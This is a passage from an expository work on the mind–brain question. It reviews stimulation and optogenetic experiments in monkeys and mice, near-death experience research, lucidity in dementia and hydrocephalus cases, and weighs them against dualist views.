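In monkeys and mice, researchers can pick a small group of neurons, find out what those neurons normally respond to, predict what will happen if they fire, and then make them fire. Researchers can't choose where a stroke or tumour damages a person's brain, and surgeons put electrodes in people only where treatment calls for it. The drawback of animal experiments is that researchers have to infer what the animal experiences from its behaviour.

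### Moving dots and a weak current

In 1990 Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome changed how monkeys judged motion by passing a current into area MT, the monkey counterpart of the V5 that L.M. lost. More than 90% of the neurons there respond best to movement in a particular direction, and those that respond best to the same direction are grouped in small columns. A current that spreads only a fraction of a millimetre should therefore excite mostly neurons that respond to the same direction.

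*Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes the task. The monkey looked at a fixed point while dots flickered in a circle off to one side. On each trial, some percentage of the dots moved together in one direction and the rest reappeared in random places. After a second or two the dots vanished, and the monkey looked at one of two lights to indicate that direction. A correct answer earned it a drink.

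Before each experiment, the researchers lowered an electrode into a column and found the column's preferred direction. They placed the dots in the part of the visual field that those neurons respond to, and moved them in either the preferred direction or the opposite one. On a random half of the trials, they passed 10 microamps through the electrode while the dots were visible. Parvizi usually gave his patients at least 200 times as much. The researchers didn't count the neurons that the current excited, but earlier work suggested that it would directly excite cells within about 85 micrometres of the tip. It may also have excited others through their connections.

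The team tested 62 sites in three monkeys. The current reliably changed the monkeys' choices at 30 sites, and at 29 of them it made the monkeys choose the column's preferred direction more often.

The researchers measured this effect in dots. Let C be the percentage of dots moving together, positive if they move in the preferred direction and negative if they move in the opposite one. Let I be 1 when the current is on and 0 when it is off. A standard model of the monkey's choices is

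P(preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bI + cC))

where *a* is any general bias towards one answer, and *b* and *c* measure the influence of the current and of the dots. Switching on the current adds *b* to the sum in brackets. Raising C by *b*/*c* adds the same amount, so *b*/*c* is the extra motion that would have changed the monkey's choices as much as the current did. It was 7.7% of the dots at one site and 20.1% at another. At the second site, an otherwise unbiased monkey would have been equally likely to give either answer when about a fifth of the dots were really moving *against* the preferred direction.

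Recordings alone could not have established this. Newsome's group had already found that single MT neurons were about as good at the task as the whole monkey. For 76% of the 60 neurons they tested, the weakest motion the neuron could reliably distinguish was within a factor of two of the weakest the monkey could. But neurons can carry information that an animal doesn't use. Cicmil and Krug (2015) give an example in *Playing the electric light orchestra*. Some MT neurons respond to depth precisely enough to account for a monkey's fine judgements of depth, yet stimulating MT changed only coarse ones.

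Like other interventions, the current rules out the monkey's own choice or alertness as the cause of the extra firing. The researchers also used the neurons' activity without the current to predict which way the choices would shift.

Damage to MT makes motion harder to judge. After Newsome and colleagues killed two or three square millimetres of it with a toxin, a monkey's threshold for judging motion in the opposite half of its visual field rose three- to eightfold. Its motion judgements in the other half stayed normal, as did its ability to see faint stationary stripes. The monkey recovered within a week with daily practice. Another monkey that lost all of MT in one hemisphere never fully recovered, but it did improve, so other areas must also contribute to judging motion.

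### A vibration that nobody applied

In 1998, Ranulfo Romo and colleagues went further and replaced a stimulus with electrical stimulation of the brain. Their monkeys had learned to compare two vibrations on a fingertip, one after the other, and report whether the second was faster or slower. The researchers replaced the second vibration with pulses of current in the part of the cortex that receives touch signals from that finger, among neurons that normally fire in time with a vibration. The monkeys made the comparison about as accurately as they had with two real vibrations.

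Both frequencies changed from trial to trial, so the monkeys could not have succeeded by learning one response to one pattern of pulses. Irregular pulses with the same average rate gave almost identical results, so the monkeys did not need a regular rhythm. As in the MT experiments, it is unclear how many neurons the current activated.

To do this task, a monkey has to remember a real vibration and compare it with electrical stimulation. That suggests the two felt alike, but it isn't conclusive, because people can match the brightness of a light to the loudness of a sound without confusing them.

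### Choosing neurons with light

An electric current excites any cells and fibres near the electrode. Optogenetics, which neuroscientists developed in the 2000s, is more selective. Researchers, often using a harmless virus, give chosen neurons the gene for a light-sensitive protein, usually one from algae or other microbes. Light opens a channel in the best known of these proteins, channelrhodopsin, which lets positively charged ions into the neuron and makes it fire. Other light-sensitive proteins silence neurons. Cells without the gene don't respond to the light.

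In *Cortical layer–specific critical dynamics triggering perception* (2019), Marshel, Kim and colleagues used the method on individual cells in the primary visual cortex of mice. They found some neurons that responded to vertical stripes and others that responded to horizontal ones, then used laser holograms to activate about 30 neurons of one kind at once.

According to the New York Times (2019), the mice had learned to lick a pipe for water when they saw vertical stripes, and not when they saw horizontal ones. They did better when the researchers showed them stripes and also activated the matching neurons. After the researchers turned off the screen, the mice licked in the dark when the laser activated the neurons for vertical stripes, as if the stripes were there. The newspaper reports that activating as few as two neurons was enough, although thousands of others then became active.

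Marshel and colleagues also tested four mice that had not learned the task and, for comparison, activated random groups with the same number of neurons. When the laser activated neurons that shared a preference, other neurons with that preference tended to become active too. Stray light is unlikely to explain this, because the analysis left out every neuron the laser had ever targeted and any neuron close to one. The laser seems to have started something like the cortex's normal response to stripes.

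Luis Carrillo-Reid, Rafael Yuste and colleagues reported a similar result the same year. They looked for neurons that tended to activate the rest of a group, and found that stimulating two of them could make a mouse lick as if it had seen the right pattern when no pattern was on the screen. Stimulating neurons that were not selective for the patterns made the mice perform worse, so the laser was not simply making them more alert or more inclined to lick.

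In 2025 Hyeyoung Shin, Hillel Adesnik and colleagues applied the technique to an illusion. When notched discs face each other in the right way, people see the edges of a bar between them that isn't there. Some neurons in the mouse's primary visual cortex respond to the illusory bar but not to the individual discs that produce it. When the researchers activated small groups of these neurons without showing the mouse anything, the surrounding cortex produced the pattern of activity that normally goes with the illusion. They measured brain activity but not behaviour, so the result isn't evidence that the mice saw a bar.

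### A fear of the wrong box

A mouse that gets electric shocks to its feet in an unfamiliar box will freeze, as mice normally do in danger, when it returns there. Neuroscientists use this as a simple test of memory. In 2012 researchers in Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory at MIT labelled neurons active in the hippocampus while mice received shocks. The next day they put the mice in a different box and shone light on those neurons, and the mice froze. According to *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus*, the light had no such effect on mice that went through the same procedure without shocks.

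The same laboratory then tried to give mice a memory of something that had never happened. *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus* (Ramirez, Liu and colleagues, 2013) used mice in which recently active neurons make channelrhodopsin unless the animal's food contains the drug doxycycline. Removing the drug for a while lets the researchers label the cells that are active during that time.

The researchers took the mice off the drug and let them explore box A, where nothing unpleasant happened. This labelled the neurons active there in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus. They put the mice back on the drug, and the next day gave them shocks in box B while shining light on the labelled neurons. When the mice returned to box A, they froze more than they had before, though they had never received a shock there. In a third box, C, they froze no more than usual.

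Ramirez and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. Mice whose labelled cells made only a fluorescent marker did not freeze in box A, and neither did mice that had channelrhodopsin but received no light during the shocks. When the team instead labelled cells that were active in box C, the mice froze in C and not in A. The groups were small, with eight and six mice in the first comparison and eleven, twelve and nine in a second. The team did not count how many neurons the light activated.

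The light was off when the mice returned to box A, so they weren't freezing out of fear of some strange sensation that the light caused. They froze because of something about the box, so the activity that the light had produced in box B must have been similar enough to the activity that box A normally produces for the fear to carry over. In another experiment, the fear also affected where mice went. Given a choice between two chambers, they avoided the one associated with the cells that the researchers had activated during shocks elsewhere.

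The same procedure failed in CA1, another part of the hippocampus. About 30% of the active cells there overlapped between boxes A and C, compared with about 1% in the dentate gyrus. Ramirez and colleagues suggest that CA1 may rely less on which cells are active than on the timing of their activity, which a laser does not reproduce.

Activating CA1 cells can still trigger a real memory. Pouget, Morier and colleagues (2026) found this in *Deconstruction of a memory engram reveals distinct ensembles recruited at learning*, using a method that labels cells over seconds rather than hours. They labelled neurons that were active at different moments while mice learned to fear a box, then activated those neurons the next day in a harmless place. The mice froze again when the researchers activated neurons from the moments of shock or freezing, but not neurons from before the shock or between bouts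 of freezing.

This experiment also tested whether such cells simply make the body freeze. Mice freeze at a threat sweeping overhead, but this doesn't make them afraid of the place afterwards. When Pouget and colleagues labelled the cells that were active during that kind of freezing and activated them later, the mice didn't freeze. Activating cells labelled during a shock also had no effect if the shock had come too soon after the mouse entered the box for it to connect the two. The cells made mice freeze only if the mice had formed a memory.

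Light can also restore forgotten memories. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, a 2026 review, cites an experiment that used light to bring back memories from infancy in adult mice.

### From what animals do to what they experience

The researchers measured eye movements, licks and freezing. A natural interpretation is that the monkeys saw more motion and the mice remembered a shock in box A.

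The monkeys weren't guessing, because guesses wouldn't follow the preferred direction of whichever column the electrode was in. The current probably didn't just push their eyes towards one light without changing what they saw, because the position of the light for the preferred direction varied widely between experiments. In one case, two sites only 250 micrometres apart shifted the monkey's choices in opposite directions. The effect also shrank or disappeared when the dots appeared in a part of the visual field that the stimulated neurons don't respond to.

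The monkeys might also have noticed an odd sensation and learned to give a particular answer whenever they had it. Fetsch, Kiani and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of Cortical Microstimulation on Confidence in a Perceptual Decision*, tested this at 63 sites in two monkeys. They rewarded only answers that matched the dots' actual motion, so a monkey got no drink if the current led it to the wrong answer. On a random half of trials, they also offered a third light after the dots had gone, and choosing it gave a smaller but certain reward. The monkeys usually took this sure bet when the motion had been weak.

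The monkeys took the sure bet less often when the current agreed with the dots and more often when it disagreed, as if the dots themselves had changed. Adding real moving dots in place of the current had nearly the same effect. The current did not make the monkeys take the sure bet more often overall, which it should have done if it had merely confused them. A current ten times stronger, which excites columns with many different preferences, made them less accurate and slightly more inclined to take the sure bet, so they could express doubt when they had it.

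Fetsch and colleagues accept that the monkeys may have been able to detect the current. If so, the monkeys didn't use this ability to avoid mistakes. They were slightly biased against choosing the stimulated direction on trials both with and without current, which was a poor strategy for an animal that could tell them apart.

In an interview with the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, Newsome said that a monkey trained to judge motion along one axis is "completely flummoxed" by the same task along another. A monkey that transfers its training so badly seems unlikely to treat an entirely new sensation as upward motion.

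Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003), in *Microstimulation of visual cortex affects the speed of perceptual decisions*, found that the current changes how quickly monkeys decide as well as what they choose, as one would expect if it added to the visual evidence. But *Reward modulates the effect of visual cortical microstimulation on perceptual decisions* reports that the effect of the current also depends on reward. The monkeys' choices therefore depend on more than what they see, and a choice alone doesn't show what a monkey sees or what it hopes to gain.

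The evidence from mice is weaker in one respect. Before the test in the dark, Marshel's team had activated the neurons while the mice were looking at real stripes, so the mice could have learned to lick in response to a sensation that was nothing like stripes. The response of the surrounding cortex makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Anne Churchland, a neuroscientist, told The New York Times that this kind of experiment can't reveal much about a mouse's inner experience.

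Better controls cannot rule out that an animal uses the information without experiencing anything. The patient GY may have done this when he bet on what was in his blind field, unless Phillips is right that he had a faint experience there. Freezing raises the same problem. Joseph LeDoux has argued that it is evidence of a defensive reaction in the brain but not, by itself, of a feeling of fear.

Researchers have occasionally tried to find out what brain stimulation looks like to a monkey. Cicmil and Krug describe an experiment with monkeys that had learned to pick the larger or more contrasting of two targets. The experimenters replaced one target with a current in the primary visual cortex, then adjusted the colour and contrast of the background until the monkeys behaved as though they could no longer see the electrical target. The results suggested that the monkeys saw a small spot, darker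 than the screen and faintly coloured. People whose visual cortex is stimulated usually describe bright spots, sometimes in vivid colours, and nobody has fully explained the difference.

People are still the best guide to what the monkeys experience. In 2006 Newsome said that he would like to have an electrode in his own brain to find out. Some epilepsy patients already have electrodes in the human counterpart of MT, and in 2011 Andreas Rauschecker, Parvizi and colleagues produced illusions of movement by stimulating it. Stimulating neighbouring regions did not produce these illusions. People with paralysis who have fine electrodes in the cortex for touch feel sensations on the hand when these are stimulated, as we would expect if Romo's monkeys felt a vibration.

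The Rauschecker study used large electrodes on the surface of the brain, so it did not repeat the monkey experiment. But monkeys have a similar area that responds to the same stimuli, and damage to it impairs the same ability. Stimulating it changes their judgements in the direction one would expect if they saw motion. It would be surprising if people saw movement under these conditions and monkeys did not. The case for mice is weaker because their brains and behaviour are less like ours, but it rests on the same kind of inference that anyone makes about other people.

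### Souls for monkeys and mice

Descartes thought animals were machines without minds, though he admitted he couldn't prove it. A dualist who agrees with him can describe Newsome's monkeys in two ways.

If the monkeys have no experiences, these experiments aren't evidence about experience. But in that case an animal without experiences can judge motion, estimate how likely it is to be right, and take a safe reward when it is unsure. People do the same things using a similar area of cortex, so it becomes hard to say what a human soul contributes to these abilities. If the monkeys do have experiences without souls, then seeing doesn't require a soul, and the dualist would need some other reason to think that human seeing does. Eccles had the same problem with the right hemisphere of split-brain patients.

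Descartes could answer that he never based his case on perception. He thought that people differ from animals because they use language and can reason about anything, and Newsome's comment on how badly monkeys generalize fits this view. Thomas Aquinas made the distinction more explicitly in the thirteenth century. He held that animals have souls of a kind, which perceive and remember only through the body and perish with it, and that only the human intellect works without a bodily organ. Egnor's argument about abstract thought belongs to this tradition. On Aquinas's view, a current or a laser should be able to change what an animal sees or remembers, so the experiments are not surprising. But his view gives the human soul a smaller role than most people expect, because seeing a colour and fearing a place would both depend on bodily organs.

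Swinburne and Hasker think that at least the more complex animals have souls much as we do, so both philosophers can explain the monkeys' perceptions the same way they explain ours. Their accounts and property dualism fit the results as well as physicalism does.

Swinburne and Hasker have to say which animals have souls. Nervous systems range from a few hundred cells in a worm to billions in a monkey, with no obvious gap between animals that feel something and animals that don't. A physicalist can say that consciousness fades as nervous systems get simpler, and that there may be no fact about exactly where it stops. A soul without parts is either present or absent, so it must appear all at once somewhere in the series, even if the first animal to have one had only faint sensations.

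The false memory is the hardest result for the instrument theory to explain, if its defender allows that mice have minds. Ramirez's mice gained a memory, so it isn't enough to reply, as the defender might about forgetting, that an injured person's mind still has its memories but can't reach them. If a mouse's mind kept its own record of the past, box A would be harmless in that record, and blocking access to it would not make the mouse afraid of the box. The defender can reply that the brain misled the mind, as an optical illusion does. But then the mind has to rely on the brain's traces even to know its own past.

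## Near-death experiences, late lucidity and missing brain tissue

In the cases described so far, changing a person's brain changed what they could experience, remember or do. Some dualists point instead to cases in which a mind seems to work better than the state of the brain should allow. Some people remember vivid experiences from around the time their hearts stopped, some patients with advanced dementia suddenly talk sensibly again, and a few people live ordinary lives although fluid fills most of their skulls. If even one of them had an experience without any brain activity, the dependence thesis would be false.

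### Memories from a cardiac arrest

When the heart stops, blood stops reaching the brain. Patients pass out within seconds, and electrodes on the scalp usually stop picking up activity within half a minute. Yet in most hospital studies, 10 to 23% of survivors later describe a near-death experience. According to *Near-Death Experiences* (Pehlivanova and Greyson, 2025), people commonly report deep peace, a sense of leaving the body, unusually sharp perception and meetings with dead relatives. Many remember the experience for decades as entirely real and lose much of their fear of death.

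The vividness of near-death experiences is compatible with physicalism, since psilocybin also produces experiences that feel more vivid than waking life. A better argument against physicalism relies on patients' accurate reports of what happened while they were unconscious, such as what a doctor said or did. Pehlivanova and Greyson cite a 2009 review by Janice Holden of 93 published accounts of such perceptions. In 92% there was some evidence that the patient was right, and in 38% independent sources, usually medical staff or records, confirmed it. Pehlivanova and Greyson call these perceptions "time anchors". They argue that if a patient correctly describes something that happened during her cardiac arrest, the experience must also have happened then, when her brain could not have produced it.

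Holden warned that people are less likely to publish inaccurate accounts, so the 92% doesn't reliably show how often patients are right. Patients may also describe a resuscitation correctly because it follows a routine many people know from television, or because they talked to staff and relatives before a researcher interviewed them.

The most famous near-death experience is that of Pam Reynolds, whose surgeons cooled her body and stopped her circulation in 1991 to operate on an artery in her brain. She later described the bone saw and a conversation about her blood vessels. But the surgeons used the saw and had the conversation well before they stopped her circulation, while she was under general anaesthesia. Some anaesthetized patients can follow a spoken request, so she may have heard both. Defenders of her account reply that she was wearing earphones that played loud clicks.

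### Pictures that only a floating patient could see

Sam Parnia, a critical care doctor, tried to test whether patients could see their resuscitation from above by hiding pictures where only someone looking down from the ceiling could see them. In his first large study, AWARE, hospitals put the pictures on high shelves. The results, published in 2014, covered 2,060 cardiac arrests and interviews with 140 survivors. Ross, Jan and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, report that 9% described near-death experiences and 2% remembered seeing and hearing the resuscitation. One of those who remembered it, a 57-year-old man, described it accurately. Neither he nor the other patient who remembered seeing the resuscitation had been in a room with a shelf, so the pictures could not be used to check their memories.

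In AWARE II, published in 2023, staff brought each patient a tablet that showed one of ten pictures and headphones that repeated the words "apple, pear, banana". Of 567 patients, 53 survived and 28 gave interviews. Eleven had memories that suggested some consciousness, and six of them described near-death experiences. Nobody identified the picture. *Awareness during resuscitation II* (2023) counts one person who identified the sounds, while Psi Encyclopedia's *AWARE NDE Studies* counts none, probably because that person picked the right fruits when asked to guess but did not remember hearing them.

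Ross and colleagues, a team that includes Parnia, then tried the test during aortic operations in which surgeons cool the body to about 20°C and stop the blood flow. Researchers therefore know in advance when the flow will stop. The team interviewed 35 patients. None remembered a picture or a word, but when asked to name the first three fruits that came to mind, three patients gave the right ones. The researchers suggest that these patients had learned the words unconsciously. But many people would name apple, pear and banana anyway, and the study had no comparison group that had not heard the words.

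These results don't support perception from outside the body, but they are only weak evidence against it. Only six people in AWARE II had near-death experiences, and not everyone who has one reports looking down at the room. At most a handful of patients have ever had a real chance to see a hidden picture.

### What a dying brain does

In 2013 Jimo Borjigin's laboratory at the University of Michigan reported that brain activity in rats does not stop as soon as the heart does. This matters because any experience during cardiac arrest would be hard to explain physically if the brain fell silent at once. Space Daily's *A 2013 University of Michigan study on rats* (2026) describes a surge of gamma waves, which are fast electrical rhythms, in the first 30 seconds after the heart stopped. The waves were more coherent across the brain than when the rats were awake.

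The laboratory then looked for the same thing in people. Xu, Mihaylova and colleagues (2023), in *Surge of neurophysiological coupling and connectivity of gamma oscillations*, analysed existing recordings from four comatose patients who had died after doctors withdrew their ventilators. In two of them, gamma activity rose soon after the ventilator was withdrawn, by a factor of 2 to 391 depending on the patient and the place on the scalp. Activity also became more closely linked in the area where the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes meet, which some researchers think is the part of the cortex most important for conscious perception.

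Nobody could ask these patients whether they experienced anything. Both patients with a surge had a history of seizures, which can produce similar fast rhythms, and movement or muscle signals inflated some of the readings. Xu and colleagues accept that the surge may be a sign of disease unrelated to consciousness. Pehlivanova and Greyson add that the patients' hearts were still beating during the recordings. That is true of most of the activity, but in one patient the coupling between fast and slow rhythms rose during and after a 33-second pause in the heartbeat. *Enhanced Interplay of Neuronal Coherence and Coupling in the Dying Human Brain* (2022), an earlier paper by another group, reports that after a dying 87-year-old man's cardiac arrest, gamma waves made up a larger share of his brain's activity, although their absolute strength fell.

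The most ambitious attempt at a physical explanation is the NEPTUNE model, presented in *A neuroscientific model of near-death experiences* (Martial, Fritz and colleagues, 2025). In this model, the process starts when oxygen falls and carbon dioxide builds up, which makes the brain more acidic. Neurons run short of energy, become easier to excite and release large amounts of transmitter. The pumps that clear transmitters also need energy, so the transmitters accumulate. In suffocating rats, serotonin rose to 100 to 200 times its normal level.

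Martial and colleagues suggest that in near-death experiences serotonin produces calm through the 1A receptor and visions through the 2A receptor, on which psilocybin and LSD also act. Dopamine may make the visions seem real, and noradrenaline may help fix them in memory. People who easily become absorbed or detached in everyday life seem more prone to these experiences.

Most of this is inferred from rats, drugs and ordinary brain chemistry. The model's creators say that it still needs testing, that they don't know which of these processes are necessary or sufficient, and that they do not explain claims of foreseeing the future. Pehlivanova and Greyson object that patients with near-death experiences have had carbon dioxide levels equal to or lower than those of other patients. They also say that the out-of-body feelings produced by stimulating the temporoparietal junction, a region behind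 and above the ear, differ from those in near-death experiences. The stimulated patients thought the feeling was an illusion and did not seem to move around outside their bodies. Martial and colleagues answer that current in one small area would not reproduce what happens when transmitters flood the whole brain. That is plausible, but no experiment has yet reproduced the full experience.

The critics' main complaint is that NEPTUNE leaves out the accurate perceptions. Martial and colleagues reply that no study has verified any rigorously enough. They also exclude dualist theories, partly because neuroscientists start from the assumption that experience arises from the brain. That assumption may be a sensible way to limit a medical review, but it isn't evidence about whether experience arises from the brain. In Martial (2025), *Reply to ‘Perils and pitfalls of near-death experience research’*,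 she and her colleagues assign dualist theories to religion and philosophy. But whether a patient can name a hidden picture is an empirical question, which Parnia's team has been trying to answer.

### When did it happen?

A survivor's memory doesn't establish whether the experience happened in the seconds before the brain failed, during resuscitation, or in the hours when the brain was recovering. In an interview for Nautilus' *The New Science of the Near-Death Experience* (2026), Martial said she suspected that it happens just before or just after the cardiac arrest, but that this was not clear. Martial and colleagues cite recordings from inside rodent neurons that make the slow recovery the more likely time.

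Chest compressions complicate the "time anchor" argument because they push some blood to the brain. *CPR-Induced Consciousness during Ventricular Fibrillation* lists patients who moved, resisted or communicated while their hearts were not pumping. A 62-year-old man reached for his breathing tube, stopped when staff explained the compressions, and gave a thumbs-up when asked. A patient in that state could remember what the staff did without having left his body.

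AWARE II also recorded brain activity during resuscitation. Although brain oxygen averaged only 43%, against a normal 60 to 80%, some patients showed rhythms like those of a conscious brain 35 to 60 minutes into CPR. Martial and colleagues consider the analysis too crude to be conclusive, and Parnia's team could not match any such recording to a patient's later memory. But if the team is right, the finding favours the dependence thesis, because a brain in cardiac arrest would sometimes be active enough to support experience.

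An accurate detail in a patient's account can show only when that part of the experience happened. A patient may have heard a nurse during chest compressions and dreamed of a tunnel of light three hours later, and remember the two as one story. Memories also change. Martial told Nautilus that her team had recorded the brain activity of 180 patients on arrival in a hospital's resuscitation room, 12 of whom had near-death experiences. The team found, for example, that someone who had not mentioned leaving the body on waking might report it two months later. Ross and colleagues describe a patient who remembered a nurse trying three times to draw blood from his wrist. When he asked her, she said she had not tried.

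Martial's team also found more complex brain activity in the 12 patients than in the others. The results are preliminary and unpublished, but they are consistent with an experiment on healthy volunteers who fainted. Some volunteers had experiences resembling near-death ones, and those with richer experiences had stronger slow waves in their cortex. Fainting and narrow escapes from accidents seem to produce such experiences about as often as real danger does, so they don't require a dying brain.

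### Clear speech late in dementia

In 2009 the German biologist Michael Nahm coined the term "terminal lucidity" for the return of clear thought shortly before death in people who seemed to have lost it. Nahm and others gathered cases from old medical books and journals. The review *Lucidity* (2026) puts the number of reports from before 1975 at fewer than 70. The patients ranged from a five-year-old boy with a brain tumour to a 91-year-old woman who had had two strokes. Of 49 cases, 41 occurred in the last week of life.

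Cases of late lucidity seem to support dualism. A disease that has been destroying a brain for years does not reverse in an afternoon. So if a woman who has not recognized her daughter for two years greets her by name and asks about the grandchildren, her memories and personality might have been intact all along in a mind that her brain could no longer express.

The old reports include only episodes that a doctor or family thought worth writing down, and episodes just before death are especially memorable. Kim, Griffin and colleagues (2021), in *Early Descriptions of Family Caregivers' Experiences With Unexpected Lucidity*, surveyed 538 people who were caring or had cared for a relative with dementia. About 62% had seen at least one lucid episode. Most episodes lasted less than half an hour, and only 10% came in the last week of life, compared with 84% in the old reports. Some of the patients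 were presumably still alive, which would lower the 10% figure, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it. Peterson, Clapp and colleagues (2022), in *Is There a Difference Between Terminal Lucidity and Paradoxical Lucidity?*, accordingly treat terminal lucidity as one kind of "paradoxical lucidity", which can occur at any time in advanced dementia.

*A Multi-Site Prospective Study of Paradoxical Lucidity in Moderate to Severe Dementia* (Tollock, Leontovich and colleagues, 2025), a later study from Parnia's group, enrolled 151 patients with a life expectancy of under a year and asked their main caregivers to log any lucid episodes. Caregivers of 93 patients recorded 267 episodes. The patient responded appropriately to what was happening in about two-thirds of the episodes, and old memories came back in about a third. Possible triggers included music, anniversaries, distress and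 changes of medication. Only 11% of eligible patients took part, and families who had already seen an episode may have been keener to join. The logs also depend on relatives' judgement of what counts as lucidity, and hope may affect that judgement.

A physicalist explanation of lucidity requires that the patient's memories survived in the brain and that something can restore access to them within minutes. It is plausible that the memories survive, because dementia disrupts the connections and chemistry of neurons before it kills them, and in mice light can bring back memories that seemed lost. The triggers offer a clue to how access returns, since music, distress and drugs can all quickly change how alert a person is. Nobody yet knows what happens in the brain during an episode. *Lucidity in Dementia* (Gilmore-Bykovskyi and Eldadah, 2022) describes six studies funded by the US National Institute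 on Aging, one of which uses audio and video to observe patients near the end of life. Such recordings would replace a relative's impression with evidence that others can check, but an explanation will also need recordings of brain activity.

Even on dualism's instrument and transmission theories, a patient can't greet her daughter unless the brain areas for hearing, speech and movement are working together again. A lucid episode is therefore evidence that the brain can still do more than it usually does, whatever the mind is. It would support dualism only if the part of the brain that recovered were one the disease had destroyed.

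### Skulls full of fluid

In hydrocephalus, fluid builds up in the ventricles, the chambers inside the brain, and pushes the surrounding tissue outwards against the skull. In 1980 *Science* ran an article about John Lorber, a British paediatrician, under the title "Is your brain really necessary?" *Long-term memory* summarizes his claims about the roughly 600 people with enlarged ventricles he had studied. In 60 of them, fluid took up 95% of the space in the skull, and half of those 60 had above-average IQs. One, a student with an IQ of 126 and a first-class degree in mathematics, had about a millimetre of tissue where most people have 4.5 centimetres. Lorber could not say whether the student's brain weighed 50 grams or 150.

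In 2007 Lionel Feuillet and colleagues in Marseille described a 44-year-old civil servant, married with two children, who had come to hospital with weakness in one leg. Doctors had treated him for hydrocephalus when he was a baby. Scans showed huge ventricles and a thin rim of brain. His IQ was 75, well below average but enough for his job. Feuillet told reporters that the man's brain looked 50 to 75% smaller than normal, but that he had not measured it. Popular accounts often say that 90% of the brain was missing.

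In hydrocephalus, a thin rim of tissue can contain a large amount of brain. The cortex of a normal adult is a folded sheet with a volume of roughly 500 millilitres. Spread evenly over the inside of a skull with a radius of seven centimetres, it would form a layer just under a centimetre thick, which would look like almost nothing on a scan next to the fluid. Brain tissue is mostly water and hardly compresses, so the fluid mainly stretches it and pushes it aside. The worst damage is to the white matter, the fibres near the ventricles that connect distant areas. *The relationship between ventricular dilatation, neuropathological and neurobehavioural changes in hydrocephalic rats* attributes part of the loss of movement and thinking in hydrocephalus to this damage.

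By the same calculation, a cortex one millimetre thick would hold only about 60 millilitres of tissue. If Lorber's student really had a layer that thin, stretching can't explain it, and most of his cortex must have been gone. But early scanners were poor at showing thin tissue next to bone, and Lorber never published the full scans and test scores. Kenneth Till, a London neurosurgeon, warned in the *Science* article that a skull can hold much more brain than a scan seems to show. The student may have had a few hundred grams of tissue, which would still be remarkable, but nobody can now check.

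A slow change also gives the brain time to reorganize, especially in childhood. *Life without a brain* (2019) describes R222, a two-year-old laboratory rat whose severe hydrocephalus researchers discovered by chance during a scan. Fluid had replaced much of its brain, thinned its cortex and squashed its hippocampus towards the back of the skull. The rat nevertheless moved normally, responded to sights, smells and touch, and did as well as other rats its age on a test of spatial memory. Scans during stimulation showed activity across the rest of its brain.

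These cases are a problem for the view that a mind needs a brain of normal size or layout, but the dependence thesis does not require that. A raven's brain weighs about 14 grams, has some two billion neurons and supports quite clever behaviour, so even a brain of 50 grams, Lorber's lowest guess, could support a good deal of thinking. Someone with an ordinary mental life and no working cortex at all would be stronger evidence for dualism, but neither Lorber nor Feuillet described such a person.

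### What would refute the dependence thesis

No one has yet obtained a result that refutes the thesis, but it is fairly easy to say what one would look like. For near-death experiences, it would have to show both what the patient perceived and when. Suppose that for each patient, a tablet shows a picture chosen at random from ten, and no one in the room knows which. One patient has a one in ten chance of naming the picture by luck, but the chance that four out of four would do so is one in 10,000. If the tablet also changed the picture every minute, a correct answer would show when the patient perceived it.

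To count as evidence against physicalism, a near-death experience would have to happen while the brain was inactive, which is hard to establish. Electrodes on the scalp miss activity in small or deep areas, so a flat recording doesn't prove that the brain is inactive. Planned operations at low temperature offer the best test, because doctors know when the patient's circulation will stop and can prepare their equipment. Even there, Ross and colleagues got usable recordings from only nine of 36 patients, and three of the nine showed slow waves after their circulation had stopped.

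If patients named hidden pictures while their brains were still active, physicalists would have a serious problem, since no known physical process could give the patients that information without the use of their eyes. But the dependence thesis could still be true, because the patients might need their brains to have the experience.

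## What kind of dependence the cases show

The dependence thesis would be true if brain activity caused experience or if experience consisted of brain activity. How well an experiment can distinguish these possibilities depends partly on its method.

| Evidence | Did researchers control the change? | Reversible? | Graded by dose? | Specific in content? | Enough to produce an experience? | Verbal report? |
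|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaesthetics | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Rarely (dreams under ketamine) | Only after waking |
| Psychedelics | Yes | Yes, within hours | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Stimulation in patients | Yes | Yes, usually within seconds | Yes | Often | Yes | Yes |
| Lesions | No | Rarely | No | Often | Rarely (new urges) | Yes, though some patients don't notice the loss |
| Split brain | Partly | No | No | Only in what patients can combine | No | Yes, mostly from the left hemisphere |
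| Animal manipulation | Yes | Yes, except for learned fears | Seldom tested | Yes | Probably | No |

No single method provides every kind of evidence. Stimulation in patients comes closest, but it seldom has any effect in the areas that matter most for thought. The methods have different weaknesses, though. A critic can always ask what else a stroke destroyed, but that objection is harder to raise against a laser aimed at 30 chosen neurons. Epilepsy patients, unlike mice, can say what they saw. Anyone who doubts that changes in the brain cause changes in experience therefore needs separate explanations for the effects of drugs, electrodes and strokes.

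A dose effect also makes suggestion a less likely explanation. Raccah and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which researchers stimulated the orbitofrontal and anterior cingulate cortex with currents of 2 to 8 milliamps. Patients felt more intense emotions when the current was stronger. To produce this pattern just to please the doctor, they would have had to guess how much current they were getting.

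Lesions give researchers the least control. Mckilliam (2024), in *A mechanistic alternative to minimal sufficiency as the guiding principle*, argues that researchers can still treat them as experiments, because something has changed one part of the brain and they can look at what followed. But nobody causes the lesion deliberately, and doctors often look for one because of the patient's symptoms.

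With any of these methods, a change in the brain might alter the report of an experience without altering the experience. Mckilliam gives the example of a rat that knows its way through a maze. Destroying its motor cortex would ruin its performance, but it would be rash to conclude that the motor cortex stores the rat's memory of the maze.

### Enabling conditions and constituents

Experience depends on the brain's blood supply, yet few would say that blood flow is part of what an experience is. Raccah and colleagues treat it as an enabling condition, something that conscious processing needs but does not consist of. They contrast enabling conditions with the neural constitution of consciousness, the activity that an experience does consist of. (Even blood flow is open to dispute, since Christopher Moore and Rosa Cao have argued that changes in it may help the brain process information.)

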